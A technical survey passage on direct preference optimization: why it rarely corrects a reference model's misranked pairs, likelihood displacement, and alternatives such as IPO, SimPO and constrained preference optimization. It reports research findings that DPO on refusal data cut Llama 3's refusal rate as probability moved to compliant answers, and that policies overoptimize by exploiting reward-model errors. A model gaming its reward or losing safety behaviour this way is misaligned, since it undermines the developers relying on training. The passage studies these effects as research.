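In the Pythia 2.8B run that the paper presents in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. Yet the loss fell steadily, and the margin grew in every group except the pairs that went from correct to wrong, where a negative margin is unavoidable. Even on the pairs that stayed wrong, the loss fell while the model still preferred the rejected response. Most of the growth in margins came from pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

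In the survey, Pythia 2.8B ranked about 47% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly before any fine-tuning. If the reference model in this run was similar, about 530 of the 1,000 pairs were ranked incorrectly at the start, and training corrected fewer than 53 of them. Ranking accuracy could then have risen by at most about five percentage points.

Many more rankings change only if training continues far past the point of overfitting. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* points out that the loss on a pair always falls as the model shifts towards the chosen response, however wrong the reference model was. Chen and colleagues conclude that the DPO objective is poorly suited to producing high ranking accuracy in practice. But the result also depends on when training stops. After one epoch the model has used each pair for a single gradient step, so most of the change in a pair's margin comes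 from training on other pairs. So the experiment is good evidence about DPO as people normally run it, but weaker evidence about the loss itself.

The experiment also covers only one training dataset, HH-RLHF, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, and its three models are small and old by current standards. Meng and colleagues found that a model trained on UltraFeedback misranks many of its own training pairs, which suggests that the problem is not limited to HH-RLHF. The 10% figure could still be quite different for a recent model.

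### The loss at which a ranking changes

How far the loss must fall before a pair changes order depends on the reference log-ratio $c$. Chen and colleagues prove that the model ranks a pair correctly exactly when

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\le-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$, which falls as the trained model's log-ratio $m$ rises. At $m=0$ the two responses are equally probable, and the loss equals $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. The loss is therefore below this value exactly when $m$ is positive and the model ranks the pair correctly. The paper also counts a tie as correct. This proof holds for any data, model size or optimizer.

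The table gives the threshold at $\beta=0.1$, the preference probability the model must predict to reach it, and the pair's weight in the gradient at that threshold.

| $c$ | Loss needed | Predicted preference for the chosen response | Gradient weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 73% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.127 | 88% | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

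In the worked example from the background section, $c=20$ and training cuts the loss by almost half, from 0.693 to 0.371. The final loss is still about three times the 0.127 at which the order would reverse. At the same loss, any pair with $c$ below 8 would be ranked correctly.

For a pair that the reference model already ranks correctly, the threshold lies above the starting loss. At $c=-20$ it is 2.13, so the loss could triple before the model got the pair wrong. The loss is therefore a poor guide to ranking accuracy unless one also knows $c$. Chen and colleagues plotted the loss against $c$ for 1,000 training pairs at the lowest validation loss, and the pairs ranked correctly were mostly those that the reference model had already ranked correctly.

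DPO does not single out the reference model's mistakes. Every pair starts with the same gradient weight, whether $c$ is 50 or −50, and for a pair with a large $c$, that weight is almost zero by the time the pair's order is about to reverse.

Reversing the ranking of such a pair can also raise the loss on unseen data. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the chosen response in pairs with $c=20$. The expected loss on these pairs is 0.562 if the model predicts 75%, but 0.627 if it predicts the 88% required to reverse the ranking. Validation loss would therefore reach its minimum before the ranking changed. Idealized ranking accuracy can fall short of 100% for the same reason.

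Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant with a squared loss, has a similar problem. Its loss on a pair is zero when $m+c$ equals a fixed target, $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a setting comparable to $\beta$. If $c$ exceeds the target, the loss is zero only when $m$ is negative, which means the model ranks the pair wrongly.

### Long responses and doubtful labels

Chen and colleagues call a pair hard to learn when $c$ is large, and they show three HH-RLHF pairs with values above 400. In all three, the chosen response is much longer than the rejected one. The dialogue about VPN providers, with $c=457.6$, is the most extreme. In another, a user asks for bath toys. The chosen response lists about twenty, and the rejected one is a short paragraph.

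At the lowest validation loss, the VPN pair had a loss of 3.05, averaged over three seeds, and the other two pairs had losses of 2.2 and 0.95. A large $c$ cannot by itself explain losses above the starting value of 0.693. Training apparently moved these pairs in the wrong direction, so the implicit reward probably ranked them incorrectly as well. The labels may be part of the reason. In the VPN dialogue, the user has just decided to consult a review site, and a brief "You're welcome" is a sensible reply. The label prefers a long paragraph of further advice, which training on other pairs may not favor.

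Doubtful labels also seem to matter when length does not. In one pair, the user wants to put heavy objects inside a piano, and the chosen response jokes about it while the rejected one warns of injury. This pair has a $c$ of only 0.26, so the reference model gives the rejected response about 1.3 times the probability of the chosen one, yet the average loss was 0.86, which is above the threshold at any $\beta$. Two other pairs with $c$ below 0.5 ended with losses under 0.2, low enough for a correct ranking unless $\beta$ is very large. In one of them, the rejected response just repeats the user's question.

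The values printed for the easiest examples are hard to believe. One rejected response is a single question of fewer than ten tokens, yet its pair has a $c$ of −675.9, which would require an average token probability below $10^{-30}$. The model probably scored more text than the paper prints, so these examples are useful for illustrating the role of length but less reliable for measuring it.

*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) defines difficulty by validation loss instead of $c$. Reversing the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss helped only marginally, so most of these pairs were probably not simple labeling errors. Larger models also benefited from training on a larger share of the difficult pairs. Some pairs that a model of Pythia's size fails to learn may therefore be learnable for a larger one.

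If hard pairs are difficult to correct, training might work better by concentrating on the others. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the loss on each pair by a small power of the predicted preference probability, which reduces the influence of pairs with a negative margin. In tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, judges preferred the resulting text to that of DPO, while giving extra weight to the negative-margin pairs produced worse results than DPO. The paper presents the method as a response to the finding that DPO rarely corrects misranked pairs, but it defines misranking by the implicit reward, which scores both responses in every pair equally before training and so starts with no errors to correct. The result concerns which pairs are worth learning from and leaves open whether DPO can fix the reference model's rankings.

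### When the chosen response loses probability

The margin can grow without the chosen response becoming more probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with the loss during training. Misranking depends on how the probabilities of the two responses compare after training, and displacement depends on how the chosen response's probability changed during training, so either can occur without the other. In each row below, $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.371.

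| Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Final ranking | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −120 → −118 | −100 → −106 | Wrong | No |
| −120 → −125 | −100 → −113 | Wrong | Yes |
| −100 → −98 | −120 → −126 | Correct | No |
| −100 → −105 | −120 → −133 | Correct | Yes |

Razin and colleagues draw the same distinction and report that the chosen response often remained more probable than the rejected one in their experiments.

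They trace displacement to the similarity of the two responses. To predict the next token, a language model forms a hidden representation $\mathbf{h}$ of the text so far and takes its inner product with a vector $\mathbf{W}_z$ for every token $z$. A higher product means a higher probability. If each response is a single token, then

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=\langle\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l},\,\mathbf{h}\rangle$$

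A gradient step on the DPO loss therefore moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction $\mathbf{W}_{y_w}-\mathbf{W}_{y_l}$. This also changes the scores of all other tokens. When the two vectors are similar, their shared components mostly cancel, and the remaining direction may favor a token with a very different meaning.

As a simplification, suppose each token's vector is a single number for how strongly it affirms, with 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $\mathbf{h}$ in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1. Adding 1 to $\mathbf{h}$ changes the score of "No" by −2, of "Never" by −3 and of "Yes" by +2. "No" rises relative to "Never", which lowers the loss, but "Yes" rises relative to both. Training also adjusts the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, so displacement is not inevitable.

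Razin and colleagues observed this pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, using one-token responses. When OLMo 1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as a lower-case "yes". *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists limited model capacity and many training samples among the proposed causes of displacement. Displacement occurred here with one prompt and one-token responses, so neither is necessary.

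In their main experiment, they tried to make Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They sampled two responses to each request and labeled refusals as preferable. The model already refused most of the time, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. DPO lowered Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The probability displaced from the chosen refusals had moved to answers that complied with the requests.

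For responses longer than one token, the paper measures similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $\mathbf{S}_w$ and $\mathbf{S}_l$ are the sums of the hidden representations over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

$$\text{CHES}=\langle\mathbf{S}_w,\mathbf{S}_l\rangle-\lVert\mathbf{S}_w\rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues trained models on 512-pair sets from UltraFeedback that differed in score. Chosen responses lost more probability in sets with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring sets. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized scores prevented the drop in refusals. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less.

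The rejected response is often the longer one in pairs with a high CHES score, whereas the chosen response is longer in the HH-RLHF pairs with the largest $c$. The reference model therefore probably already ranks the pairs most prone to displacement correctly. Filtering them out may keep the chosen responses from becoming less likely without improving ranking accuracy much.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) also reports displacement, in Llama 3 8B Instruct trained for four epochs on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. The paper also proves that the DPO loss can be derived from a weaker version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the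 dataset has at least as high a reward, an optimum of this weaker objective gives both members of a pair at most $1/e$, or 37%, of their reference probability. Because the proof concerns optimal solutions, it shows that the loss permits displacement but does not predict how much will occur in a given run.

### The part played by rejected responses and data quality

Most of a margin can come from lowering the probability of the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the loss approaches its minimum as this probability goes to zero, almost regardless of the chosen response's probability. In their example, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the chosen response's probability to 1 would add only 0.09 to the margin at $\beta=0.1$, whereas lowering the rejected response's probability can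 increase the margin without limit.

The probability of a long response can rise far more than this illustration suggests, since it starts near zero. But raising it substantially means making many of its tokens more probable, while making a single token very improbable is enough to sharply lower the probability of a rejected response. In an experiment with vision-language models, *ACPO* (2026) reports that DPO ended with implicit rewards of about +2 for chosen responses and −25 for rejected ones, so the rejected reward accounted for more than 90% of the margin. The paper calls this displacement because the chosen reward had declined from an earlier peak. The result does not meet Razin and colleagues' definition, because a positive reward means that the chosen response is still more probable than before training.

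When both responses become less probable, the lost probability tends to go to text the model already favored. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) summarizes their explanation, which is that the gradients on rejected responses dominate and concentrate probability on the most likely token at each position. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both this concentration and falling probabilities for both responses in Pythia 410M trained on HH-RLHF. The four-group experiment used the same dataset and model family, so displacement and uncorrected rankings may well have occurred together in it.

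The large influence of rejected responses on the loss does not make their quality equally important. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied one side of the pairs at a time. Better chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. Their explanation starts from a formula for the model that minimizes the DPO loss:

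$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, which the derivation assumes are drawn independently. If a response is rare among the chosen ones, the ratio is small for a wide range of values of $\pi_l$, so many sets of rejected responses lead to a similar optimum.

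Pan and colleagues also state that a gradient step leaves the probability of any response outside the data unchanged. That cannot hold in a run with displacement, because the probability the pair loses must go to other responses. Their formula describes an optimum that a run stopped early may never approach. The experiments on data quality do not depend on either result, but they measure the quality of the trained model's output, not its rankings.

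The threshold result suggests that ranking accuracy depends on a different property of the data, the size of $c$. Chen and colleagues recommend stronger reference models and repeated rounds of DPO on fresh responses from the model itself. Two responses of similar length from the same model should usually have closer log-probabilities than a long paragraph and a two-word reply. The highest ranking accuracies that Deng and colleagues reported came from training on pairs of the models' own responses, but the reward model that selected those pairs probably also made the labels more consistent.

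## Changing or removing the reference model's influence

If a large reference log-ratio $c$ keeps DPO from correcting a ranking, one remedy is to change how the reference model enters the loss. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* argues that DPO shares RLHF's objective only when the reference model is good enough, and adds a margin to the loss to compensate when the reference model is not. Earlier, IPO set a fixed target for improvement over the reference model, and SimPO removed the reference model altogether.

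### The claim of conditional equivalence

Let $\Delta r$ be the true reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The best solution to the RLHF objective shifts the reference model's log-ratio by $\Delta r/\beta$, so its own log-ratio is

$$m^*=\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}-c$$

This is positive only if $c<\Delta r/\beta$. The paper's central theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this inequality holds for every pair in the dataset. It also states that if the inequality fails for some pair, RLHF produces a model that does not prefer that pair's chosen response, while DPO optimizes for a separate goal, improvement over the reference model.

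Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\Delta r$ is the log-odds of the share $\alpha$ of raters who prefer the chosen response, so the inequality is equivalent to $\alpha>\sigma(\beta c)$, the condition under which Chen and colleagues' perfect optimizer ranks a pair correctly. With $\beta=0.1$ and a 75% majority, the condition holds when $c$ is below $\Delta r/\beta\approx 11$, so a pair with $c=5$ meets it but a pair with $c=20$ does not.

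The paper also defines an "undesirable solution space" of models that improve on the reference model but still prefer the rejected response. For a single pair, these are the models with

$$-c<m<0$$

The trained model in the running example has $c=20$ and $m=-12$, which puts it in this region. The paper argues that training can get trapped there because the gradient weight shrinks as $m$ approaches zero. At $\beta=0.1$, the weight on this pair falls from 0.50 to 0.12 by the time the order reverses, which slows training but does not stop it. The region also exists for every pair with a positive $c$, including pairs that meet the theorem's condition.

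### Why the theorem does not hold as stated

The main text presents the condition as necessary for the step in DPO's derivation that replaces the reward with a log-ratio. But that step is algebra and works whichever response the optimal model ranks higher. The paper's appendix acknowledges this and says the condition is needed only for the two objectives to be equivalent.

Chen and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for any reference model, provided the DPO loss weights the raters' preferences in their true proportions. When $c$ is too large, both methods produce models that favor the rejected response to exactly the same degree.

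The objectives separate when each pair carries one fixed label. The loss on a pair is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(m+c))$, which keeps falling as $m$ rises, so its minimum lies at infinity. RLHF with the true reward still stops at $m^*$. This difference has nothing to do with the theorem's condition, as the two example pairs show:

| | $c=5$, condition met | $c=20$, condition violated |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum $m^*$ | +6 | −9 |
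| Fixed-label loss at $m^*$ | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| Fixed-label loss at $m^*+10$ | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| Loss with true proportions at $m^*$ | 0.562 | 0.562 |
| Loss with true proportions at $m^*+10$ | 0.640 | 0.640 |

Moving beyond the RLHF optimum lowers the loss on both pairs when the label is fixed, but raises it on both when the true proportions are used. The objectives therefore disagree only when the label is fixed, regardless of $c$.

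The published proof of the "if and only if" switches between the two cases. The sufficiency argument treats the RLHF optimum as the point of maximum likelihood, which requires the true proportions. The necessity argument relies on the loss falling when $m$ is raised on a violating pair, which requires a fixed label. The same step would work on a pair that meets the condition. A later proof in the appendix gives DPO the same finite optimum as RLHF, $\Delta r/\beta-c$.

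The comparison also favors RLHF by giving it the true reward while DPO gets only labels. In practice, RLHF must learn its reward from the same labels. An explicit reward model that fits one fixed label per pair can also lower its loss indefinitely by widening the gap between the two scores. Early stopping, limits on the reward and the influence of similar pairs keep the scores finite, but they may work differently in the two methods. Any such difference would be in how the methods handle limited data, which the theorem does not analyze.

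Several weaker claims are still true. A model can reach a low DPO loss while preferring rejected responses, and when the reference error is larger than $\Delta r/\beta$, even the optimal model prefers the rejected response. Fixed labels can also push DPO towards extreme probabilities. But they put the optimum at infinity, where the model ranks every training pair correctly, whereas the RLHF optimum for the pair with $c=20$ lies inside the undesirable region. A real DPO run on fixed labels therefore misranks training pairs because it stops well short of the optimum.

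The paper accepts that RLHF can also prefer the rejected response, but describes this as a transparent trade-off that developers can fix by adjusting $\beta$ or the reward model. It argues that DPO, in contrast, fails without any visible sign. The loss curve indeed doesn't show the failure, but $\beta$ has the same effect on DPO's optimum, and developers can calculate $c$ for every pair before training.

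### How often reference errors are too large

In the paper's measurements of Llama 3 8B Instruct at $\beta=0.1$, 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition. The reference log-ratio had a standard deviation of 46.7, while $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20.

The second number is suspiciously small. It implies an average reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that 50.5% of raters would prefer the chosen response. The rewards are probably not on the same scale as rater log-odds. Because the correction is so small, the violation rate nearly equals the share of pairs that the reference model misranks. The two differed by at most 0.3 percentage points in the paper's tests with deliberately worsened reference models.

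A more realistic correction would lower the violation rate, but violations would still not be rare. If the log-ratios are roughly normally distributed and 75% of raters prefer the typical chosen response, about 37% of pairs would violate the condition. This estimate is rough, but it supports the paper's practical concern that reference errors are often too large for the reward to outweigh at this $\beta$.

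### Constrained Preference Optimization

The paper's remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization. It shares the abbreviation CPO with Contrastive Preference Optimization, an older method that drops the reference model and adds a supervised fine-tuning term. The constrained method adds a bonus for ranking the dataset's pairs correctly to the RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

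The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The derivative of $\log\pi$ is $1/\pi$, so the bonus has a stronger effect on improbable responses. Following the same steps as DPO's derivation, and substituting the reference model's probabilities for the unknown optimal ones, gives

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta(m+c)-\tilde\gamma\big)\big],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

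Setting $\gamma$ to zero recovers DPO. The extra margin $\tilde\gamma$ raises the optimal log-ratio by $\tilde\gamma/\beta$, so a large enough $\gamma$ makes the log-ratio positive for every pair. In the example with $c=20$ and a 75% majority, $\tilde\gamma$ must exceed 0.9.

This guarantee makes the method less accurate about the strength of preferences. Once the extra margin reverses the order in the example, the implicit reward corresponds to a preference of at least 88%, although only 75% of raters agree. The method also enforces doubtful labels more strongly, and the paper warns that the method may amplify biases in the data.

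The printed formula is hard to reconcile with the experiments. A whole response has a tiny probability, so $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is enormous. If the chosen and rejected responses have log-probabilities of −120 and −100, the paper's preferred $\gamma$ of 0.25 gives a margin of about $3\times10^{51}$. The gradient weight would then be 1 for almost every pair throughout training, and the method could not give harder pairs more weight. Performance also dropped when $\gamma$ fell below 0.2, which the paper attributes to an insufficient margin, but under the formula a $\gamma$ of 0.1 would still give a far larger margin than needed. The code may use per-token averages instead. If the chosen response in this example has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, these averages would give a margin of about 1.1.

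The main experiment used two benchmarks to compare versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with each method. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges responses against those of a baseline model, and the length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The constrained method reached 26.6%, against 25.9% for SimPO and 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which uses harder prompts, it reached 32.6%, against 30.0% for SimPO and 28.9% for DPO. The 90% confidence intervals of the constrained method and SimPO overlap on Arena-Hard.

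In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately worsened the reference model by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. They then ran DPO and the constrained method on the remaining pairs.

| Data used to worsen the reference model | Pairs it misranked | Length-controlled win rate, DPO | Length-controlled win rate, constrained method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53.2% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
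| 30% | 56.9% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.1% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

The advantage over DPO is much larger here than in the main experiment. The constrained method also lost at least 6 points from the 34.0% it reached under the same judge with the original reference model, though the paper calls it robust. Fine-tuning on rejected responses also damages the model's writing, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the model's rankings.

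The researchers also tracked the share of training pairs in the undesirable region. This share started at zero, because no pair had yet improved on the reference model, then rose and later declined. It fell quickly under the constrained method, but many pairs remained in the region under DPO. This is the most direct evidence that the extra margin changes rankings, although a pair can also leave the region if its ranking becomes worse than it was under the reference model.

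The researchers also tested a simpler remedy. DPO's target for a misranked pair is in effect the reference model's negative log-ratio, so they replaced every negative log-ratio with zero and otherwise kept the DPO loss. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for the constrained method, so removing negative targets was not enough to produce the gain.

That result also bears on a stricter variant that the paper proposes but does not test. The variant requires $m$ to be at least some minimum $g$ on every pair, and its loss is approximately

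$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\max(-c,\,g))\big)$$

For a misranked pair, the variant replaces the reference model in the loss with $g$. When $g=0$, this is the remedy that did poorly, so the variant's formal guarantees are not evidence that it would generate better text.

### IPO's fixed target

IPO keeps the reference model but asks for a fixed amount of improvement on it. In the notation used here, its loss on a pair is

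$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\left(m+c-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

At zero loss, the model ranks a pair wrongly whenever $c$ exceeds the target $1/(2\tau)$. Chen and colleagues also proved that if $c$ is below the target, a loss smaller than $(1/(2\tau)-c)^2$ guarantees a correct ranking. The table shows the zero-loss solution for a pair with $c=20$ at the four values of $\tau$ that Meng and colleagues tried when tuning IPO.

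| $\tau$ | Target $1/(2\tau)$ | $m$ at zero loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −19.5 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 1 | −19 | Wrong |
| 0.1 | 5 | −15 | Wrong |
| 0.01 | 50 | +30 | Correct |

On a fixed label, DPO's loss always falls as $m$ increases, so minimizing it pushes $m$ up without bound. IPO's squared loss prevents this by penalizing the model for going past the target, but it leaves some pairs misranked at the optimum.

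Disagreement among raters reduces the target further. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of $m+c$, so minimizing the average loss gives

$$m^*=\frac{2\alpha-1}{2\tau}-c$$

At $\tau=0.01$, a 75% majority produces a correction of 25, enough to fix the example, while a 65% majority produces only 15. The correction cannot exceed 50 even when agreement is unanimous, whereas in DPO it grows without limit as agreement approaches 100%.

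Lowering $\tau$ would fix more rankings but move the trained model further from the reference model. The VPN dialogue described earlier, with $c=457.6$, would need $\tau$ below about 0.0011. The same target would then apply to every pair, including those the reference model already ranked correctly. As an alternative, Chen and colleagues suggest a separate target for each pair, based on its $c$. They also tried a compromise within DPO that multiplies $c$ by an adjustable factor.

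### SimPO and the removal of the reference model

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, takes the reference model out of the loss. Its reward is $\beta$ times $a$, the average log-probability per token, and the chosen response must win by a target margin $t$ (which the original paper writes as $\gamma$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w-a_l)-t\big)\big],\qquad a_i=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}$$

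Meng and colleagues used $\beta$ between 2 and 2.5 and $t$ between 0.3 and 1.6. These values of $\beta$ are not comparable with DPO's because they multiply an average instead of a sum.

With SimPO, the loss at which a ranking becomes correct is the same for every pair, $\log(1+e^t)$, or 1.31 at $t=1$, whereas DPO's threshold depends on $c$. SimPO also gives misranked pairs more weight from the first step. With $\beta=2$ and $t=1$, the gradient weight is 0.88 for a pair whose chosen response is behind by 0.5 in log-probability per token, and 0.12 if it is ahead by 1.5. DPO would give both pairs a weight of 0.50 at the first step.

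Meng and colleagues found that SimPO's reward and average log-probability ranked every UltraFeedback training pair the same way. Under DPO, almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had the opposite order by average log-probability. SimPO's two rankings agree by definition, because its reward is the average log-probability multiplied by a constant, but both can still be wrong.

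Their test on held-out pairs is more informative. SimPO's length-normalized ranking accuracy was consistently higher than DPO's implicit reward accuracy, so SimPO's own likelihoods ranked unseen pairs better than DPO's implicit reward did, even though DPO's loss trains that reward directly. Accuracy rose further with a larger $t$, but the chosen responses became less probable on average.

SimPO does not guarantee a correct ranking by raw probability. In the running example, where the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, the pair would count as correct under SimPO even though the rejected response as a whole is still far more probable.

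Training directly on raw probabilities worked badly. When Meng and colleagues removed SimPO's length normalization, the length-controlled win rate of the Mistral 7B base model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model produced long, repetitive text. This happened because a long chosen response starts with a low total log-probability, so the loss pushes the model to make long sequences more probable in general. The rank correlation between length and average log-probability was 0.82 without the normalization, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's reference model thus helps offset the effect of length, and SimPO needs length normalization to replace it.

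SimPO also drops the explicit penalty for moving away from the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the model stayed reasonably close anyway, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pre-trained models. They warn that the loss could in principle fall while the text degenerates. SimPO had higher length-controlled win rates than DPO in all four of their main settings, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. In the 2026 comparison on Llama 3 8B Instruct, its lead was only 0.8 points.

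*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* objects that SimPO is a heuristic that follows from no RLHF objective. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derive its core from an objective that replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]+\beta\,\mathcal{H}[\pi(y\mid x)]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

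The term with $Z(x)$ cancels within a pair, as it does in DPO, and leaves a reward equal to $\beta$ times the log-probability. This corresponds to DPO with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability, so $c$ is zero and the two accuracy measures are equal. The derivation answers part of the objection, but Çağatan and Akgün acknowledge that it does not produce the length normalization or the target margin, which they describe as practical additions.

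The optimum of the entropy objective gives equal probability to any two responses with equal reward, even if one of them is unnatural. Without a reference model, the reward alone would therefore have to keep the model's language fluent. SimPO avoids this problem in practice by starting from a fine-tuned model and training briefly on a fixed set of responses.

Çağatan and Akgün tested the objective without that protection, in online training where the model generates new responses and a reward model scores them. They trained three sizes of Pythia to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, training with the entropy bonus quickly led to overoptimization, in which the trained model exploits errors in the reward model and writes worse text. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its supervised starting point even at learning rates 10 and 20 times lower, while training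 with a KL penalty remained stable at $10^{-6}$. The 1-billion-parameter model improved at $10^{-7}$, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus. The runs used single seeds, so the differences between model sizes may be partly chance. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO's fixed dataset and target margin partly replace the stabilizing effect of a reference model, and online training with an entropy bonus has neither.

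## Whether better ranking brings better generated text

Training with SimPO changed both the models' rankings and their win rates, so those results cannot show whether better rankings lead to better text. Chen and colleagues examined the connection more directly in two experiments on Pythia 2.8B. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its reference model, but moved in opposite directions once it was further away.

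### Two experiments on Pythia 2.8B

In one experiment, researchers tracked DPO training on HH-RLHF from the start to the point of lowest validation loss. At successive checkpoints, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the reference model. The researchers also recorded ranking accuracy and how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

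Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early in training. Win rate then fell while ranking accuracy kept rising, although ranking accuracy improved only modestly overall. Loss was still falling on both training and test data as win rate fell, so ordinary overfitting cannot explain the decline. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would therefore have missed the one with the highest win rate. With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences between neighboring checkpoints may be noise.

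The other experiment varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying the reference log-ratio by a factor $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m+\gamma c)\big)\big]$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and $\gamma=0$ removes the reference model from the loss. Chen and colleagues trained models with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and measured the best model at each value.

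With this loss, the model ranks a pair correctly when the pair's loss is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta\gamma c)$. The table applies this threshold to a misranked pair with $c=20$ and $\beta=0.1$.

| $\gamma$ | Loss at the start | Gradient weight at the start | Loss needed for a correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.127 | 0.88 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.313 | 0.73 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.127 |
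| 2 | 0.127 | 0.12 | 0.018 |

A small $\gamma$ concentrates training on the reference model's mistakes, and a large one shifts it to pairs the model already ranks correctly. For example, a correctly ranked pair with $c=-20$ has a starting weight of 0.12 at $\gamma=0$ and 0.88 at $\gamma=2$.

Accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more. At lower values, which give the reference model less influence, they no longer moved together. Ordinary DPO is just below 1.25. When plotted against how far their weights had moved, the nine models showed the same pattern as the checkpoints of the DPO run. Weakening the reference model's influence makes rankings easier to correct but does not necessarily make the model write better. Both experiments used one model family and one dataset, so 1.25 is unlikely to be a general threshold.

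### Good classifiers and good generators

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found that models that wrote better text were often worse at classifying preference pairs. The paper compared offline training, which uses a fixed set of pairs as ordinary DPO does, with online training, in which the model keeps writing new pairs and a separate preference model labels them. The preference model had learned from the same fixed pairs, so online training used no additional human judgments. Both kinds of training used the IPO loss.

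The experiments used four datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model replaced human raters. It relabeled all the training pairs and judged the trained models, most of which had 770 million parameters. Each trained model answered 2,048 prompts, and the judge compared its answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

The online models generally had higher win rates than the offline models at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. But the offline models classified about 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while the online models classified around 50% or fewer correctly. Among the offline models, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between classification accuracy and win rate.

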